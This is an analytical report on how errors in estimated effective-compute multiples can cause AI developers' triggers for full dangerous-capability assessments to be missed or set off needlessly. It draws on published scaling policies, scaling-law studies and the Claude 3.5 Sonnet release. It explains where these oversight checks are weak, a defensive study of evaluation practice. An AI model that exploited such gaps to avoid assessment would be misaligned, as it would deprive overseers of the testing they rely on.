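# Handling uncertainty in effective-compute estimates that trigger AI safety assessments

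## What an effective-compute trigger is and why its accuracy matters

An effective-compute trigger is a rule an AI company uses to decide when to repeat its most thorough safety tests. The company estimates how far a new model has advanced beyond the last one it tested in full, expresses that advance as a multiple of training compute, and tests again if the multiple reaches a preset threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published such rules in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds of 2, 4 and 6 respectively. An error in the estimate can put the multiple on the wrong side of the threshold, and the company may then skip necessary tests or run unnecessary ones. Very little published work addresses how to handle that error.

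### The assessment, and the case for a cheap rule

In a dangerous-capability assessment, evaluators try to establish whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe or cause one by acting on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set its thresholds in two areas, weapons and AI research. The lowest weapons threshold was a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lowest threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also covered cyberattacks and persuasion.

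A full assessment, which Anthropic called "comprehensive", is slow. Under the 2025 policy, staff had to map the most likely routes to harm and argue that they had missed no important ones. They had to run tests along those routes and check that a low score reflected the model rather than a badly built test. They also had to try hard to draw out the model's capabilities, using versions without safety training and giving them the fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. The policy also required a forecast of how far the results would rise before the next round. The findings went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. Anthropic wanted the tests and the decision finished ideally within about a month.

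A developer cannot do all that for every version of every model. In the first edition of its policy, Anthropic (2023) explained that evaluating a model halfway through training takes effort, and that serious tests would probably require fine-tuning, which makes them very time-consuming. So the company spaced the tests out, which risks overshoot, where a model passes the level of concern between one round and the next. To keep the overshoot small, a company needs to track continuously, and with little effort, how far its models have advanced since the last round.

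Training compute is the obvious candidate for a trigger. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate it before the run begins, and more compute has generally produced better models when methods are held constant. But better data or a better architecture can yield a stronger model from the same number of operations, and a trigger based on the raw count would miss that gain.

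### Effective compute and the baseline curve

Effective compute is meant to account for both the amount of training compute and the efficiency of the training recipe. It expresses a model's performance as the training compute that an older, fixed recipe would have needed to match it. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Suppose a developer uses twice as much compute as it did for its previous model, with a new recipe that needs half the compute for a given result. Effective compute has risen fourfold, although the number of operations has doubled.

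The developer needs a baseline curve to convert a test result into a compute figure. It trains a series of increasingly large models with the same recipe and records each model's training compute and result, which may be a test score or the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It then fits a smooth curve through these points. The developer gives a new model the same tests and reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the same result. It does the same for the reference model, the last one to go through a full assessment. The new model's compute figure divided by the reference model's is the multiple, k, which the developer compares with the trigger, T.

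Every step of this is inference, because effective compute cannot be counted directly the way operations can, and much of the result depends on the choice of tests and baseline recipe. In the same footnote, Anthropic said it planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the measurement "an open research question" and added that it might replace the concept with something similar.

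Published definitions of effective compute also differ. In 2023 Anthropic described it as roughly the compute a model would have taken without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning, and gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track it. By 2025 Anthropic was measuring it by performance on tasks relevant to the dangers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) defines effective compute as a single metric that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute using scaling laws, which are fitted relations between those quantities and performance. OpenAI used the term in its beta framework without defining it. A 4x increase under one company's definition may therefore not be 4x under another's, and the same applies to Anthropic's 2023 and 2025 definitions.

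An effective-compute trigger can also miss large improvements made after pretraining, through fine-tuning, better prompting, or software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Anthropic had no metric for these gains in 2025 and measured them in calendar time instead, which is why its trigger came with a second, time-based ground for assessment.

### The three published triggers

Anthropic published first, in September 2023, and committed to evaluating its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute", during training if necessary, and every three months regardless. It expected that more dangerous models might need a smaller compute interval, such as 2x. A revision in October 2024 kept the 4x interval but extended the three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent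 testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

By the 2025 version, the rule had two stages. Staff ran a quick preliminary check, then a full assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. Anthropic defined this as "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment. The 4x figure lasted until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

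In December 2023, OpenAI chose the tightest figure, 2x. It promised to evaluate as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes a shorter statement of the commitment, which calls for evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Read literally, the two wordings differ on whether an increase of exactly 2x requires an evaluation, but nobody could measure effective compute precisely enough to tell when that applies.

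Google DeepMind's May 2024 figure was the loosest. Google was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and hoped to have the framework running by early 2025. Google roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

A smaller multiple means more testing. Over a 64-fold rise in effective compute, a 2x rule requires six rounds of testing, a 4x rule three, and a 6x rule two. All three companies have since changed their rules, and Anthropic, for one, no longer uses a multiple to decide when to test.

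### Missed and needless triggers

An error in the estimated multiple matters when the estimate and the true multiple fall on opposite sides of the trigger. A missed trigger occurs when the true multiple is at or above the trigger but the rule requires no full assessment. A needless trigger occurs when the true multiple is below the trigger but the rule requires a full assessment. Nobody ever observes the true multiple, so a company can make either mistake and never find out.

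Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic held that a model below the "notably more capable" standard needed no further testing. An estimate of 3.9 when the true value was 4.5 could therefore mean skipping the entire procedure, unless the six-month rule applied or the officer used their discretion to require it. The model might well be harmless, but nobody would have tested it to find out. In 2023 Anthropic had committed that if a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, it would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene senior staff to consider deleting them.

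A needless trigger can take up to a month or so of specialists' time and may delay a release. It also takes those specialists away from building better tests. Anthropic relaxed its three-month interval because of the same complaint.

The early rules softened the effect of an error partly by comparing each new model with the last fully assessed model rather than its immediate predecessor. Suppose that two successive models each have three times the effective compute of the one before. Neither reaches 4x relative to its immediate predecessor, but the second reaches 9x relative to the last fully assessed model, and an ordinary estimation error would not bring that below 4x. A missed trigger therefore usually only delays the assessment, though the delay may last for months while the public is already using the first model.

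The other is the safety buffer, the distance in effective compute between the point where a model sets off the warning tests and the point where it becomes dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x, larger than its 4x interval, so that training could continue during evaluations. The buffer also has to absorb measurement error. If a model falls just short of setting off the warning tests, it is about 6x below the danger point, and the next round of tests comes when the company measures a further 4x increase. If that measurement is right, the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger point (6 divided by 4). If the true multiple is 1.5 times the measured one, the model has already reached the danger point when the tests begin, and any training during the tests takes it further.

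Google DeepMind had even less room for error. It set the testing interval at 6x and designed its warning tests so that a model would pass them before it came within 6x of a critical level. Because the two figures are equal, the guaranteed part of the buffer leaves no margin for error. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary published just after the framework's release, pointed out that OpenAI had no real equivalent of a buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its own 6x figure but kept the 4x trigger. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about how large the buffer should be, and it replaced the figure with informal forecasts of how far further scaling and research would raise the results. That admission is reasonable, but dropping the figure made the accuracy of the 4x measurement more important, since no stated buffer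 remained to absorb a mistake.

The same measurement also affected a more drastic decision, whether to pause training. In 2025, Anthropic committed that if it could not yet provide the security a model required, it would pause training of any later model with comparable or greater capabilities. It defined "comparable" as 1x or more in effective compute. An error in that measurement could stop a training run unnecessarily or let one continue that should have stopped.

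### A running example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A developer has a trigger of 4. It tests a new model, reads the result off its baseline curve, and gets a best estimate of 2.8 for the multiple. The log standard error, s (the standard error of the multiple's natural logarithm), is 0.35.

The logarithm is there because errors in a multiple are themselves multiples: being wrong by a factor of two upwards is the counterpart of being wrong by a factor of two downwards. An s of 0.35 corresponds to a factor of about 1.4, so one standard error either way runs from roughly 2.0 to 4.0. For a 90% interval one goes 1.645 standard errors each way:

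2.8 × e^(±1.645 × 0.35) ≈ 1.6 to 5.0

The trigger of 4 lies inside that interval. The developer's most likely value is comfortably below 4, but its measurement does not rule out a true multiple of 4, or of 4.5. The trigger clauses in the three companies' documents do not settle whether the developer must assess this model in full, because each sets a figure without specifying how sure the company must be that a model is above or below it. There are five possible answers to this question.

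1. The developer can act on the best estimate, which at 2.8 is below the trigger, and skip the assessment.
2. It can act on the upper bound, the top of a one-sided 95% interval, which at about 5.0 is above the trigger, and run the assessment.
3. It can build a fixed margin into the trigger beforehand, in which case the answer depends on the size of the margin: this model escapes a trigger lowered to 3 but not one lowered to 2.5.
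4. It can ask first whether the model belongs on the baseline curve at all, and reassess in full whenever it cannot place the model there, whatever number the fit produces.
5. It can stop using the multiple and decide on other grounds, such as the time since the last assessment or a judgement that the model is significantly more capable.

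## How uncertain a measured multiple is

Research on scaling laws supports a rough range of 0.15 to 0.55 for s, which the running example sets at 0.35. The confidence interval a developer would normally report covers only part of that error, because it treats the choice of test and the shape of the baseline curve as fixed.

### From loss to multiple

When a developer measures performance by loss, the baseline curve usually has the form

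L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nothing can predict text perfectly. A sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The developer picks the values of E, A and α that best fit its baseline runs.

To get effective compute, the developer solves the formula for C. Let r stand for L − E, the part of the loss that more compute could still remove. A model with a remaining loss of r has an effective compute of (A/r)^(1/α). Dividing the new model's figure by the reference model's gives

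k = (r_old / r_new)^(1/α)

or, in logarithms,

ln k = (1/α) × ln(r_old / r_new)

Because A cancels, an error that affects only A does not change k. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) multiplies every model size in the data behind the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used fit from 2022, by the same constant and then refits the law. The counterpart of A changes but the exponent barely does, so a similar error would leave k almost unchanged. Another distortion, which the paper calls a systematic bias, changes the exponent and would therefore change k. A cancels only if the developer reads the compute for both models off the curve. If the developer takes the reference model's compute from its records instead, an error in A also affects k.

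Small errors in r grow mainly because they are divided by the exponent α, which is well below 1. A 1% error in r becomes an error of about 7% in k when α is 0.15, and about 20% when α is 0.05. Published exponents cover most of that range. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) fitted an exponent of 0.057 to a series of five models, and the version of the Chinchilla law fitted in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives about 0.18.

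Suppose that r falls from 0.32 for the reference model to 0.26 for the new one, and that α is 0.15. The logarithm of 0.32/0.26 is 0.208, and dividing by 0.15 gives 1.38, so k is about 4.0. If the developer set the floor E 0.03 too low, the true values of r are 0.29 and 0.23, and the true k is about 4.7, even if both loss measurements were perfect. Setting E too low therefore makes the estimated multiple too small, which can lead to missed triggers. If E is correct but the true α is 10% lower than the estimate, the true k is about 4.7 instead of 4.0. If the true α is 10% higher, k is about 3.5.

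The floor example holds α fixed, which overstates the problem when there are good baseline data near the models being compared. A developer that refits the curve with a higher floor will also get a steeper exponent. If its baseline runs span the range between the two models and determine the slope there, α rises to about 0.167 and k returns to 4.0. The errors in the floor and the exponent stop offsetting each other once the new model lies well beyond the largest baseline run. This is likely for frontier models, since few developers would spend a frontier budget on rerunning an old recipe.

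### What a standard interval includes

Errors in k come from noise in the test results, the fitted values of E, A and α, the choice of test data, and the choice of curve form. A standard interval includes the error from the fitted values and some of the error from noise.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It fits one chosen curve and records how far each run is from it. It then creates an artificial dataset by adding each run's deviation, with a plus or minus sign picked at random, to the curve's prediction for that run, and refits the curve to this dataset. It repeats this up to 4,000 times and takes a 95% interval from the spread of the results.

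This interval reflects the scatter in the baseline runs and the uncertainty that scatter creates in the curve's floor, height and exponent. Every refit uses the same test and the same type of curve, so the interval leaves out any uncertainty from those two choices. It also leaves out the noise in the new model's own result, which the developer has to add separately because the new model is not one of the baseline runs.

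Some intervals account for even fewer sources of uncertainty. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resamples only the results held back for checking the predictions and keeps the fitted laws fixed. The paper states that its intervals leave out uncertainty from training seeds and curve fitting, which a reader couldn't tell from the "95%" label alone.

### Noise in the test results

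Training the same model twice, with different random starting values and data order, gives slightly different losses. Karypis and colleagues measured this variation while testing a new method of encoding word positions. With three runs per method at 217 million parameters, the standard deviation was at most 0.0020 nats, the unit of loss. For their own method, it fell to 0.0004 nats at 608 million parameters.

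If both losses in a comparison have an independent error of size σ, then

s ≈ (1/α) × √((σ/r_old)² + (σ/r_new)²)

In the worked case, a σ of 0.002 gives a small s, about 0.07, but the same σ gives a larger s as models approach the floor and r shrinks. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model three times to check σ.

Benchmark scores can be much noisier than losses, which average over a very large number of words. If two models both score around 70% on a hypothetical benchmark of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If a fourfold increase in compute normally raises the score by 10 points, the sampling of questions alone gives an s of 0.40. With 5,000 questions, s would be 0.13. Giving both models the same questions would reduce it somewhat. This matters because Anthropic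 applied its 2025 trigger to performance on automated tests, and a test narrow enough to be relevant to a particular risk may not have thousands of questions.

### The fitted curve

The Chinchilla law is the best-documented case of a fit that looked more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues published it in 2022 after training over 400 models to find how best to divide compute between model size and data. Their formula has one term for model size and another for data, and the two combine into a single curve like the one above when a developer divides its compute optimally.

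Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They refitted the law and estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting it thousands of times, each time to 240 results drawn at random with repeats allowed. The exponents were 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. The standard error for E was 0.03, the same amount as in the worked case.

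The original paper reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how the best model size grows with compute. The 80% interval in the re-analysis was roughly 50 times as wide, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original lead authors traced the overly narrow interval to a setting that stopped the fitting software too early, both in the main fit and in the bootstrap, so the estimates barely moved from their starting points. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted the data from the original paper's charts by another method and also found an interval more than forty times wider than the reported one.

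The original and corrected fits give very different multiples. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 1.974, roughly what the corrected law predicts for a model with Chinchilla's compute, and the new model has a loss of 1.940. Then k is about 3.9 under the corrected law and about 2.3 under the original. If the trigger were 3, the new model would need a full assessment under the corrected law but not under the original. A software fault explains part of that gap, so it is not a fair measure of ordinary uncertainty. But ordinary uncertainty is also large. Raising the corrected E by one standard error, with the exponents fixed, increases k from 3.9 to 5.8, and lowering it by one standard error reduces k to 3.1. Refitting the exponents would narrow that range by an amount that depends on how strongly the errors in E and the exponents are correlated.

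In their smaller study, Karypis and colleagues could barely identify the floor, E, from five baseline models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Every value of E from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted those models to within 0.006 nats, a margin so small that noise between runs could move the best-fitting E anywhere in that range. At the largest size, the estimated efficiency gain of their new method ranged from 0.98 to 1.12 depending on E. The true gain can't be below 1, because the new method achieved a lower loss at every size.

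The resulting error would be moderate for a trigger. On their best fit, a hypothetical successor to their largest baseline model might have four times its effective compute. With E at 0.3 and the exponent that goes with it, the multiple is about 3.7. With E at 1.0, it is about 4.4. That spread is bad for a developer trying to measure a 3% improvement but tolerable for one trying to detect a fourfold increase, as long as the estimate is not close to the trigger.

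Reading the curve further from the baseline runs is riskier. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that error in the exponent increases a forecast's uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted range, and that estimating the floor adds more uncertainty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent curves, each fitted to 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, and small-scale laws extrapolated successfully across a factor of ten. Much further out, the comparison depended mostly on the estimated floors, which varied greatly between samples.

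Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much two curves can diverge when both fit the data about equally well. On synthetic data, they found two fits, each within 1% of the best possible fitting error, whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the range of the training runs. They then fitted four real series of models from the literature by the usual method and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At the same extrapolation distance, the compute estimates for a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from imperfect optimisation, since the usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the best achievable.

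A trigger involves a fourfold step rather than a 300-fold one, and both models share much of the error in the curve. If the disagreement grew evenly with the logarithm of distance, the most extreme curves would differ by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.4 over a fourfold step. If those extremes are two standard errors either side of the middle, s is 0.16 to 0.30. Both assumptions are crude, and disagreement probably grows faster far from the data than near it. Still, the estimates suggest that a developer can reduce this error substantially by including a few large baseline runs.

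### The choice of tests and baseline

The overall multiple depends on how the developer weights different kinds of data, and collecting more data does not determine which weights to use. Suppose a new model has a multiple of 5.2 on coding data and 3.1 on science data. If the developer averages the logarithms with equal weights, the overall multiple is 4.0. Putting 70% of the weight on coding gives 4.5, and putting 70% on science gives 3.6. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not set the weights for its planned mix. The multiple under each weighting could have a narrow interval, and whether any of these multiples tracks danger is a separate question.

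The choice of baseline recipe matters at least as much. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. To convert that score into compute, they estimated how much a model's score rises when the same recipe gets more compute. This slope was 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with an average of 0.168. The multiple is e raised to the power of (gain in score ÷ slope), so a gain that counts as fourfold at the average slope is 3.2-fold on the LLaMA 2 slope and 7.0-fold on the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Across the three families, the logarithm of this multiple has a standard deviation of about 0.4. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

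A formal interval can reveal little about this problem, as their estimates of yearly progress show. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of 5 (95% interval 2 to 10) using the slope from LLaMA, 4 (1 to 10) using the slope from LLaMA 2, or 20 (7 to 50) using the slope from LLaMA 3.1. Each interval takes its slope as given, so the last estimate lies well outside the other two intervals.

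Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now applies the same method to 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.7 on the index, with a 90% interval of 159.0 to 164.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 apart on the 2025 paper's scale, so at the average slope a fourfold increase in compute raises the score by about 5.5 points. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is slightly wider than that, which corresponds to a log standard error of about 0.45 in its effective compute. For GPT-5.1, with an interval of 148.6 to 150.8, the log standard error is about 0.17. Models tested on the same benchmarks probably share some of their error, which would make the multiple between them more certain than if their errors were independent.

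Indices made up of different tasks also disagree. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses a gap between Anthropic's capability index and Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the top end. Two such indices could put the same model on opposite sides of a trigger without either being wrong.

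Even with the test and the baseline settled, the efficiency gain from a new recipe can depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, more demanding one. A developer that measured the gain in small experiments and applied it to a large model would underestimate the multiple.

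The effect may be much weaker between more similar recipes. Gundlach and colleagues found almost identical exponents for modern transformers and for versions without several improvements made since 2017. But their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so the result is little direct evidence about frontier models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes to the transformer that do improve the exponent, the best of which gives a 1.55-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. According to the same paper, incorrectly scaled training settings produce a worse baseline law. A developer that tunes its new recipe more carefully than the old one will therefore overstate its progress.

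Multiplying the gains from separate improvements cannot replace these measurements. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the changes leading from the LSTM to a modern transformer and got a factor of 21.7, but when they tested all the changes together, the gain was a factor of 7.9.

### The form of the curve

Within the range of the baseline runs, the type of curve makes little difference to the measured multiple. Karypis and colleagues estimated their efficiency gains both from a fitted curve and from straight lines drawn between neighbouring models on a logarithmic compute scale. The two sets of estimates never differed by more than 0.009, on gains of 1.03 to 1.07. But the researchers rejected straight lines on an ordinary compute scale because the true curve bends below them, and with tenfold gaps between models this method would seriously overestimate the multiple.

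Beyond that range, the choice of curve matters more, and a good fit doesn't guarantee accurate extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on a large set of training runs. Both fit well, explaining 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation. When extrapolated to larger models, the Chinchilla formula had about three times the error of the alternative (1.48 against 0.47). But at the furthest extrapolation their errors were almost equal, so even in hindsight it isn't obvious which curve is better.

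An interval can widen when it includes uncertainty about which formula to use. An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), used 231 models to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. With its preferred formula, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten formulas that predicted best barely changed the median, at 7.8 months, but widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. The preferred formula implies a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times, and the pooled estimate implies 1.6 to 256 times.

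The same study estimated that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which corresponds to an s of about 0.67. The study had to rely on results that many teams had published with inconsistent data and methods. A developer comparing its own models can control both, so its estimates should be less uncertain.

### A reasoned range for s

The figures below are inferences from this evidence, not measurements of any company's multiple. They apply to a single comparison with a multiple of about 4, between models that belong on the baseline curve. Errors can also build up over a chain of comparisons. The low column is for loss measured on a large, fixed dataset, with a well-tuned baseline and baseline runs close to the new model. The high column is for benchmark scores, with a less certain baseline and a longer extrapolation.

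| Source of error | Low | High | In a standard interval? | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the test results | 0.03 | 0.15 | Baseline runs only | Karypis and colleagues; hypothetical benchmark of 5,000 questions |
| Fit of E, A and α | 0.05 | 0.30 | Yes | Karypis and colleagues; Besiroglu and colleagues; Mlodozeniec and Frei |
| Choice of tests and baseline | 0.15 | 0.40 | No | Ho and colleagues (2025) for the high figure; judgement for the low one |
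| Form of the curve | 0.02 | 0.20 | No | Karypis and colleagues for the low figure; judgement for the high one |
| All four combined | 0.16 | 0.56 | | Square root of the sum of squares |

Adding the squares assumes that the four errors are independent, which is only roughly true. The largest entries are also the least certain, since the 0.40 for tests and baseline is based on only three model families. A benchmark with a few hundred questions could by itself push s above the range.

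The middle of the range is close to the 0.35 in the running example. With an s of 0.35, a best estimate of 4 has a 90% interval of about 2.2 to 7.1. A developer that counted only the first two rows would report an s between 0.06 and 0.34, even if it included the noise in the new model's own result.

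## Acting on the best estimate

The simplest way to handle this uncertainty is to ignore it and compare only the best estimate with the trigger. In the running example, the developer would skip the assessment whether s was 0.1 or 0.6.

Companies with effective-compute triggers probably acted on their best estimates. Their trigger clauses include no uncertainty range, and Anthropic gave none when it announced that particular models had fallen below 4x. This is an inference, because a company could have calculated a range privately and found that all of it lay below 4x.

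### How often the rule errs

Suppose that the errors in ln k follow a normal distribution with standard error s and average out to zero. The probability that a model with a true multiple of k gets an estimate below the trigger is then

P(estimate < T) = Φ((ln T − ln k) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a true multiple of 5, a trigger of 4 and an s of 0.35, the bracket comes to −0.64, and 26% of the distribution lies below that. The table repeats the calculation for other multiples and for both ends of the plausible range of s.

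| True multiple | Type of error | s = 0.15 | s = 0.35 | s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Needless trigger | under 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | Needless trigger | 3% | 21% | 30% |
| 4 | Missed trigger | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Missed trigger | 7% | 26% | 34% |
| 6 | Missed trigger | under 1% | 12% | 23% |
| 8 | Missed trigger | under 1% | 2% | 10% |

A model exactly at the trigger goes unassessed half the time, however good the measurement is. Better measurement only narrows the range around 4 in which the rule is unreliable. If s were 0.35 and true multiples were spread evenly between 2 and 8 on a logarithmic scale, the rule would misclassify about 20% of models, and half of those errors would be missed triggers.

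A developer sees only the estimate and has to infer the true multiple from it. If it had no prior reason to favour one multiple over another on the logarithmic scale, an estimate of 2.8 implies a 15% chance that the true multiple is 4 or more, and an estimate of 3.9 implies a 47% chance. The rule therefore requires an assessment only when the model has at least an even chance of having reached the trigger. That cut-off is sensible if missing a trigger is no worse than running a needless assessment, but too high if missing a trigger is worse.

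The rule also doesn't protect against bias. In the earlier example, setting the floor too low reduced a true multiple of 4.7 to a measured 4.0. With that bias and an s of 0.35, the developer would miss a true fivefold increase 43% of the time, compared with 26% without the bias.

### The case for the rule

Anyone who has the estimate can apply the best-estimate rule and later check whether the company followed it. A rule that uses the estimate's uncertainty, s, can lead to arguments about s, and the evidence on s is poor. One developer might count only test noise and curve fitting and report an s of 0.06, while another might count every source of error and report 0.56. Under the best-estimate rule, both would make the same decision if they had the same estimate.

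The policy still has to define "best estimate", because the median and mean of the plausible multiples differ. Errors that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale are skewed upward on an ordinary one, so when s is 0.35 the mean is about 6% above the median. A developer whose median is 3.8, just below the trigger, would have a mean of 4.04, just above it.

A defender of the best-estimate rule can also argue that the 6x safety buffer in the 2023 policy already allowed for error. Anthropic made its warning tests easy to trigger. In the test of autonomous abilities, it set the pass mark at half the tasks and counted a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries. If a model had only just failed the warning tests, the best-estimate rule would have a 12% chance, at an s of 0.35, of missing it by the time it reached the danger point. Most models would start further from the danger point.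 On this view, a second allowance for error would duplicate the protection the buffer already gives.

That argument depends on the buffer being as large as assumed. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, but relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. If the real buffer in that domain was 4x, the rule would miss half of the models that had just reached the danger point.

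The better argument for acting on the best estimate is that a missed trigger usually only delays the assessment, because the next model is still compared with the same reference model. If the rule misses a model with a true multiple of 5 and its successor has twice the effective compute, the chance of missing the successor too is only about 2%, even if the measurement error carries over in full.

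### The rules behind the estimate

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic backed up the fourfold multiple with a six-month limit on accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains, and with the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical forum post on the October 2024 version, quotes Anthropic's estimates that the compute used to train frontier models had grown 4.2x a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8x a year. Together these make about 11.8x a year. At that pace a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first, and errors in the multiple would have mattered little.

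But a company's models improve in jumps. If a developer finishes a model with a true multiple of 5 two months after the last assessment and misses the trigger, the model will go another four months without a full assessment, until the time limit requires one. Testing could then take another month.

The limit was also loosely worded. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and the forum post argued for a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. In the discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the policy already meant this. Other participants disagreed about whether the six months ran to the start or the end of an assessment. One critic accepted that Anthropic surely meant six months at most, but complained that such wording made it hard to say what the company had committed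 to. The post's author considered six months acceptable at the time, but expected to be uncomfortable relying on tests that old once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. The author also acknowledged that testing every final model before release delays releases and encourages rushed evaluations.

The officer's discretion could catch any missed trigger, but only if the officer had a reason to suspect one. An officer who sees only an estimate of 3.6 would probably treat it as a pass, but seeing its 90% interval of 2.0 to 6.4 would give the officer a reason to test. A developer that acts on the best estimate should therefore still calculate the interval and show it to whoever holds this power. At Anthropic, that person was a senior executive. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer,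 to succeed Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer.

If a full assessment put a model just below a danger threshold, a footnote in version 2.2 also let the officer limit further training to less than the default 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. This allowed a smaller interval where a missed trigger would be most dangerous.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known decision under a 4x trigger dates from June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reference model was Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's most capable model, which had undergone the full evaluation protocol. In the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic acknowledged that the new model was more capable but said it "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold". Anthropic did not publish the multiple or a range, or explain how it had measured effective compute. The policy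 at the time also required an evaluation every three months, which Anthropic's explanation did not mention.

The published scores showed uneven progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 50.4% for Opus, and 71.1% on mathematics problems, against 60.1%. The largest gap was on an internal coding test, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%. Each problem gave the model an open-source codebase and a description of a bug fix or new feature. The model had to find and edit the right files, typically three or four, and its code had to pass hidden tests.

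Anthropic ran safety tests anyway, explaining that it still had a lot to learn about how often to test and had made voluntary commitments to governments to test before major releases. Its staff tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, measured how much it helped non-experts with related tasks, and set it hacking challenges and software engineering problems. For each area, they chose in advance a score that would prompt the Responsible Scaling Officer, the evaluation leads and outside experts to meet. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release, and METR, an independent evaluator, made an initial study of the model's autonomous abilities.

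The model scored below every preset threshold, and Anthropic classified it at AI Safety Level 2, its category for models that do not pose a risk of catastrophe. The company warned that, even after it corrected for refusals, its results might understate what a version without safety training could do.

Some readers concluded that the 4x trigger was too high. They considered the coding test a good measure of skills relevant to autonomous action, and argued that such a large jump in the score should have been enough to require an assessment. One proposed that Anthropic at least commit to revisiting the trigger whenever a dangerous-capability score was 10% or more above the prediction from its main metric. Another suspected that the effective-compute multiple was misleading for a model trained on unusually large amounts of data for its size.

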